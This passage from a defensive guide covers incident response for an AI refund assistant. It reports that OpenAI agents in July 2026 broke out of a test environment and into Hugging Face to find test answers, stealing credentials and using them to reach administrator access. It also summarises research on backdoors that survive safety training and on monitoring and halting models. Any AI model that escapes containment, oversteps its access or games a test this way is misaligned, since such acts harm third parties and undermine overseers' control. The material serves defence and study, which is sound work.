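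| A planted code appears in a reply | Security engineer on call | 15 minutes, day or night | That reply |
| Both checks flag a chat | Trained support staff | 30 minutes | Refunds in that chat |
| Refunds pass the daily ceiling | Payments manager on duty | One hour | Further automatic refunds |
| Linked accounts send near-identical requests | Fraud analyst | Same working day | Requests above a low hourly limit |
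| The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm | Machine-learning lead | Next working day | Nothing |

Automatic actions should be narrow and easy to undo. A program can revoke a token in a second, and an engineer can issue another a few minutes later if the alarm was false. Deleting data, closing a customer's account or shutting down the whole assistant should require a person. Otherwise an attacker could take the assistant offline by sending messages that set off the detector.

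The alert should include the request ID and release number, so the recipient can find the matching entries in the audit trail. If the recipient doesn't respond in time, the alert should go to someone else. The retailer can test this by using a harmless token from the wrong machine at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response.

### The cost of blocking honest customers

Suppose each wrongly blocked customer costs the retailer an average of €5 in staff time and lost sales. If the first detector blocks requests on its own, it turns away about 56 honest customers for every attack it stops, at a cost of about €280. The refund cap limits most attacks to €50, so blocking would lose money. With the second check, the retailer blocks about 1.2 honest customers per attack, at a cost of about €6, so blocking is worthwhile. The retailer might reasonably accept the €280 cost to stop an attack that could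 expose a home address.

An average false-alarm rate can hide who is most affected. Gao found that false alarms can be concentrated in particular groups of tasks. At the retailer, customers who write in a second language might trigger the detector repeatedly. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and 许 points out that honest users blocked by mistake are charged too.

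Better detectors can't remove every error, because an honest customer and a thief can both write "my parcel arrived broken". Anthropic similarly found that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and that checks on accounts and institutions are also necessary. The retailer can ask for a photo or check the delivery record before it refuses a refund, and it should give every blocked customer a quick way to reach a person.

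Staff can count the blocks they overturn, which gives the retailer a rough measure of its false alarms. Missed attacks are harder to count. If four get through in a million requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests has only a 0.4% chance of including one. The retailer should instead send known attacks through the live system from fake customer accounts and count how many raise an alert.

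## Responding to an intrusion and restoring the system

When an alert turns out to be real, people have to make hard decisions quickly, often at night and without knowing how far the intruder has got. The retailer should therefore agree in advance on the order of work and who is authorized to make each decision.

### The order of work

Suppose a token that belongs to a training machine appears on a second machine. The response goes like this:

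1. Confirm the alert. The engineer on call checks whether a colleague has just replaced a server. If nobody can explain the alert within 30 minutes, the team treats it as an attack.
2. Contain the damage. The engineer cuts the suspect machine off from the network but leaves it running, because switching it off would erase the evidence in its memory. The payments manager turns off automatic refunds.
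3. Revoke credentials. The team replaces every credential that the machine could read, including those that have shown no sign of misuse.
4. Preserve evidence. Someone copies the machine's memory, disk and logs to separate storage and records their hashes.
5. Find the affected artifacts, using the lineage records.
6. Restore clean servers and a clean model.
7. Notify regulators, customers and suppliers.
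8. Test the repair by repeating the original attack, which should now fail.

Some of these steps overlap. Legal deadlines for reporting a breach can start as soon as the team confirms it, so someone should begin drafting the notice while the engineers are still working. But the team has to contain the intrusion before issuing new credentials, because an intruder who still controls a machine can steal them from it.

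An intruder who has taken a signing key can make new tokens, so revoking tokens one at a time is not enough. This happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, when agents found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The retailer should replace the key, then search shared folders for leftover copies.

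### Why a clean server can run a bad model

With ordinary software, a company can usually recover by erasing a compromised server and installing clean copies of its programs. This may not be enough for the retailer, because the rebuilt server will load an adapter from storage. If that adapter was trained on poisoned records, the new server will approve the same false refunds as the old one.

The right repair depends on how early in the pipeline the intruder got in.

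| What the intruder could change | What a signature check on the adapter finds | What to restore |
|---|---|---|
| One live server | No fault, correctly | The server, with the same adapter |
| The adapter file, after signing | A mismatch | The signed copy |
| Training data, code or machines | No fault, although the adapter may be bad | An adapter from before the intruder had access |
| The signing service | No fault, although the intruder may have signed the file | An adapter whose hash the outside auditor recorded earlier |

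The retailer should identify the earliest date the intruder could have had access, which may be weeks before the first suspicious log entry. It should also check whether the intruder edited the system prompt or the test questions.

Restoring the system does not undo a theft. The retailer can revoke a stolen token but not a stolen adapter, so it has to assume that the thief will keep querying the adapter to extract pieces of customer records.

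### Rolling back, retraining or removing the behaviour

Rolling back to an older adapter takes hours and needs no new training. In the Monday attack, the ninth adapter is live and the second is the last clean one, so the retailer loses seven weeks of updates by rolling back. The assistant may then lack information about recent products, but staff can add some of it by editing the help pages.

Retraining recovers the lost updates, provided someone first finds and removes the planted records. If some remain, the new adapter may learn the same backdoor. The retailer should start from the untouched base model rather than the suspect adapter, and exclude replies that suspect adapters generated from the training data. The training run takes about six hours, but the tests and canary stages take another week.

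If the model was expensive to make, engineers may prefer to keep it and try to train the bad behaviour out. This may not work, because Hu et al. and Syros et al. both found that backdoors can survive further training on clean data. Neither team tried to remove a specific, known backdoor, so a targeted attempt might do better.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Backdoors survived the training and were most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers also trained models on prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

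Removing knowledge has proved difficult too. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several removal methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, which means most of the knowledge was still in the weights after removal.

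Weaker planted behaviors fade more easily. For example, the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded during clean training. But engineers can measure this fading only if they know what to look for. If they know one trigger phrase, they can confirm that it no longer works, but the intruder may have planted another.

Removal isn't worth the risk for a 200-megabyte adapter. The retailer should roll back at once and then retrain. If the fault is in the base model, the retailer should switch to another model. Removal makes more sense for a developer that cannot replace its model quickly, but only with strict outside limits, such as the refund cap.

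### How the Hugging Face intrusion spread

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the security test they were taking. Both companies have published detailed accounts, which show how a response works under pressure.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of the processing machines reveal its settings, including credentials for the live system. About eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07 UTC, an agent used a separate flaw to run a command on one of these machines. The retailer has a similar weak point wherever its data-cleaning programs open files that customers have sent.

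OpenAI reports that its agents eventually ran code on 41 of the processing machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

Ordinary mistakes with credentials made the Hugging Face breach possible. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that a single stored secret contained 136 keys, and that the agents registered 181 devices with one key without setting off an alert. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error gave one shared credential administrator rights in several clusters.

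### What detection saw and who was told

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlations between several signals revealed the compromise. A summary by noze says this correlation was missing, but the company's own disclosure is the better source.

The problem was getting a person to act on the warnings. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the monitoring system combined the signals correctly but did not raise the alert's severity or page the engineers on call. Kaspersky adds that the company's defences had blocked similar attempts over several days and that nobody had followed them up. An attacker who makes dozens of attempts deserves attention even if every one is blocked.

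The delay mattered because the agents moved quickly. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster around midnight on Saturday, nearly eight hours after the first command. Isolating the processing machines that evening might have prevented this. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 46 hours after the first command, when the security team had already cut off network access.

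### Reconstructing the attack

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of its investigation, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters (groups of related actions) from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily counts that noze lists also total 17,613.

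| Date | Recorded actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 UTC | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 UTC | 1,130 | 1.3 |

The first two days were mostly preparation on an outside machine, so the total includes actions taken outside Hugging Face. Most of the actions failed. Hatagale counts only 56 that took data out, about 0.3% of the total, so an investigator reading a random sample of 100 entries would probably have seen none of them.

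Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs, which the responders retrieved from the outside machine while fighting the intrusion and matched with Hugging Face's records. The agents had encrypted much of their material but left keys behind. The retailer cannot expect an intruder to leave readable logs, which is a good reason to keep a complete audit trail of its own.

The responders first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs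 from leaving the company.

Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also found more than a plain scan of the logs, which, according to noze, recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the team found after working out the agents' encryption.

The company advises others to choose and test a model for this work before an incident. The retailer could use its open-weight base model, but it should run a separate copy, without the adapter, on machines the intruder could not have reached. If the retailer suspects the base model itself, it needs a different one. The model should have no access to other systems, because logs of an attacker's activity may contain text that acts as an instruction to the model. Staff should check its conclusions against the original log entries.

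### Rebuilding, and proving that nothing changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters, and changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, any day of the week.

SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images (saved copies of a machine's software). The agents had left test code on many machines, and investigators could not distinguish it from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding a suspect machine takes some computing time, but keeping a compromised one could let the intruder back in. The SANS article describes an industry post-mortem that the article's author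 co-wrote and Hugging Face's team reviewed.

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and that it had verified its published packages and container images as clean. The second statement is stronger. According to noze, the packages and images matched their expected hashes, which is close to proof that nobody had altered them since the hashes were recorded. "No evidence" means that investigators searched and found nothing, so its value depends on where they looked and how complete the records were.

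noze says the company's review of its private code repositories found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate lines of work). But OpenAI reports that its agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change the code. The proposal never reached released software. The branch no longer exists, so a review of only the surviving branches could have missed the change.

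The retailer should word its own findings just as carefully. An auditor can check the claim "All our stored adapters match their signed hashes", but a match doesn't rule out that the adapters were poisoned before the retailer signed them.

### What each control did

The table combines OpenAI's report with the analyses by Kaspersky, Hatagale and noze. Kaspersky and Hatagale's employer sell security services, but most of their recommendations are basic precautions that don't require a particular product.

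| Control | What happened at Hugging Face | What could have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of programs that open outside files | The processing machines had too little | Processing each file on a machine with no useful credentials |
| List of permitted web addresses | It blocked some requests, but did not cover files on the machine itself | Blocking local files as well |
| Least privilege | One credential opened several clusters | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |
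| Cloud account permissions | They stopped the agents from making real changes to the cloud account | This control worked |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | The agents passed commands and results through ordinary public websites | Allowing connections only to named destinations |
| Anomaly detection | It linked the signals, but nobody got a page | Automatic escalation when blocked attempts pile up |
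| Hashes of released software | They showed that packages and images had not changed | This control worked |

No single control in the table would have been enough. Isolation would probably have helped most because it applies at the point of entry, but the agents kept trying new routes when one failed. Separate credentials for each cluster would have limited them even after they got in.

### What OpenAI changed

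OpenAI also had early warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account with administrator access, took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

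The company did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials in its investigation and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own incident, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same attack.

OpenAI then had to contain the model as well as its servers, because rebuilding the servers could not fix the model's behaviour. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for similar shortcuts, such as getting at a hidden answer, and that these had become more common as training went on. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main research model and others derived from it. It later moved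 the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the other copies.

A system now monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but the company made it already knowing what the attack looked like.

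In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the average rate on 11 July, the agents would have taken about three more actions in 35 seconds, but about 160 during a 30-minute discussion of whether to stop them. Any programs the model has started on other machines keep running after the halt, so responders still have to find them and revoke their credentials.

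### Whom to notify, and when

If an intruder copies or alters customers' personal data, Article 33 of the GDPR generally gives the retailer 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its data protection authority. It does not have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, but it still has to keep a record of it. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the retailer to tell the affected customers without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours, so the retailer should check the current deadline whenever it reviews its plan.

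If the retailer runs an online marketplace for other sellers, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive may also apply. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

Article 73 of the AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or sooner in the worst cases. The refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The retailer should therefore tell its base model's developer about any fault it finds in the weights.

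The first notice of an intrusion will be incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, while it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It later reported in a timeline that the agents had accessed five datasets connected to the security test and some records of search queries. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports three partial datasets, based on the industry post-mortem.

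Early figures often change. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections are better than silent edits because they preserve a record of what each organisation knew at the time. In its first notice, the retailer should separate what it has confirmed from what it is still checking, and give the date of the next update.

### A recovery drill for the retailer

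The retailer should rehearse the whole response twice a year on a copy of its pipeline that uses invented customer data. The organisers recreate the Monday attack with a harmless backdoor that makes the assistant answer in rhyme. They add the planted records before the third adapter is trained, and the ninth adapter is live when the rehearsal begins. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the organisers use a training machine's token from the wrong computer and start timing the response.

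| Time since the alert | Target | The team passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The engineer on call responds | A person replies, not an automatic message |
| 45 minutes | The team confirms the attack or treats it as real | The log shows who decided |
| 50 minutes | Refunds are off and the suspect machine is isolated | A test refund and a test connection both fail |
| 2 hours | The team has replaced the exposed credentials | Every old credential fails, including a copy hidden in the development environment |
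| 4 hours | The evidence is in separate storage | The copies match their recorded hashes |
| 8 hours | The team has listed the affected artifacts | The list includes adapters three to nine and any trial versions |
| 12 hours | The second adapter runs on rebuilt servers | The saved attacks fail, and the trigger no longer produces rhymes |
| 24 hours | A draft notice is ready for the regulator | It separates confirmed facts from open questions |
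| 48 hours | The team has tested the repair | The organisers repeat the original attack and it fails |
| Two weeks | A retrained adapter is live | It has passed the full tests and both canary stages |

The retailer should adjust these initial targets after the first drill, but it shouldn't relax one just because the team missed it. While automatic refunds are off, staff must handle about 300 a day by hand. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day, so the plan needs at least four people who can be called in at the weekend.

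The organisers should add complications. They can bar the team from using commercial AI models, so that it has to analyse the logs with its self-hosted one. They can also close the company's chat system for an hour, because an intruder might be reading the responders' plans there. The agents at Hugging Face obtained credentials for its messaging platform. The organisers should also make one important person unavailable, to check that someone else can approve a release.

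The organisers should also make last week's adapter the easiest one to restore. It loads quickly and passes the ordinary tests, but contains the backdoor. If the team restores it, the drill continues until someone notices the rhymes, and the organisers record how long that takes.
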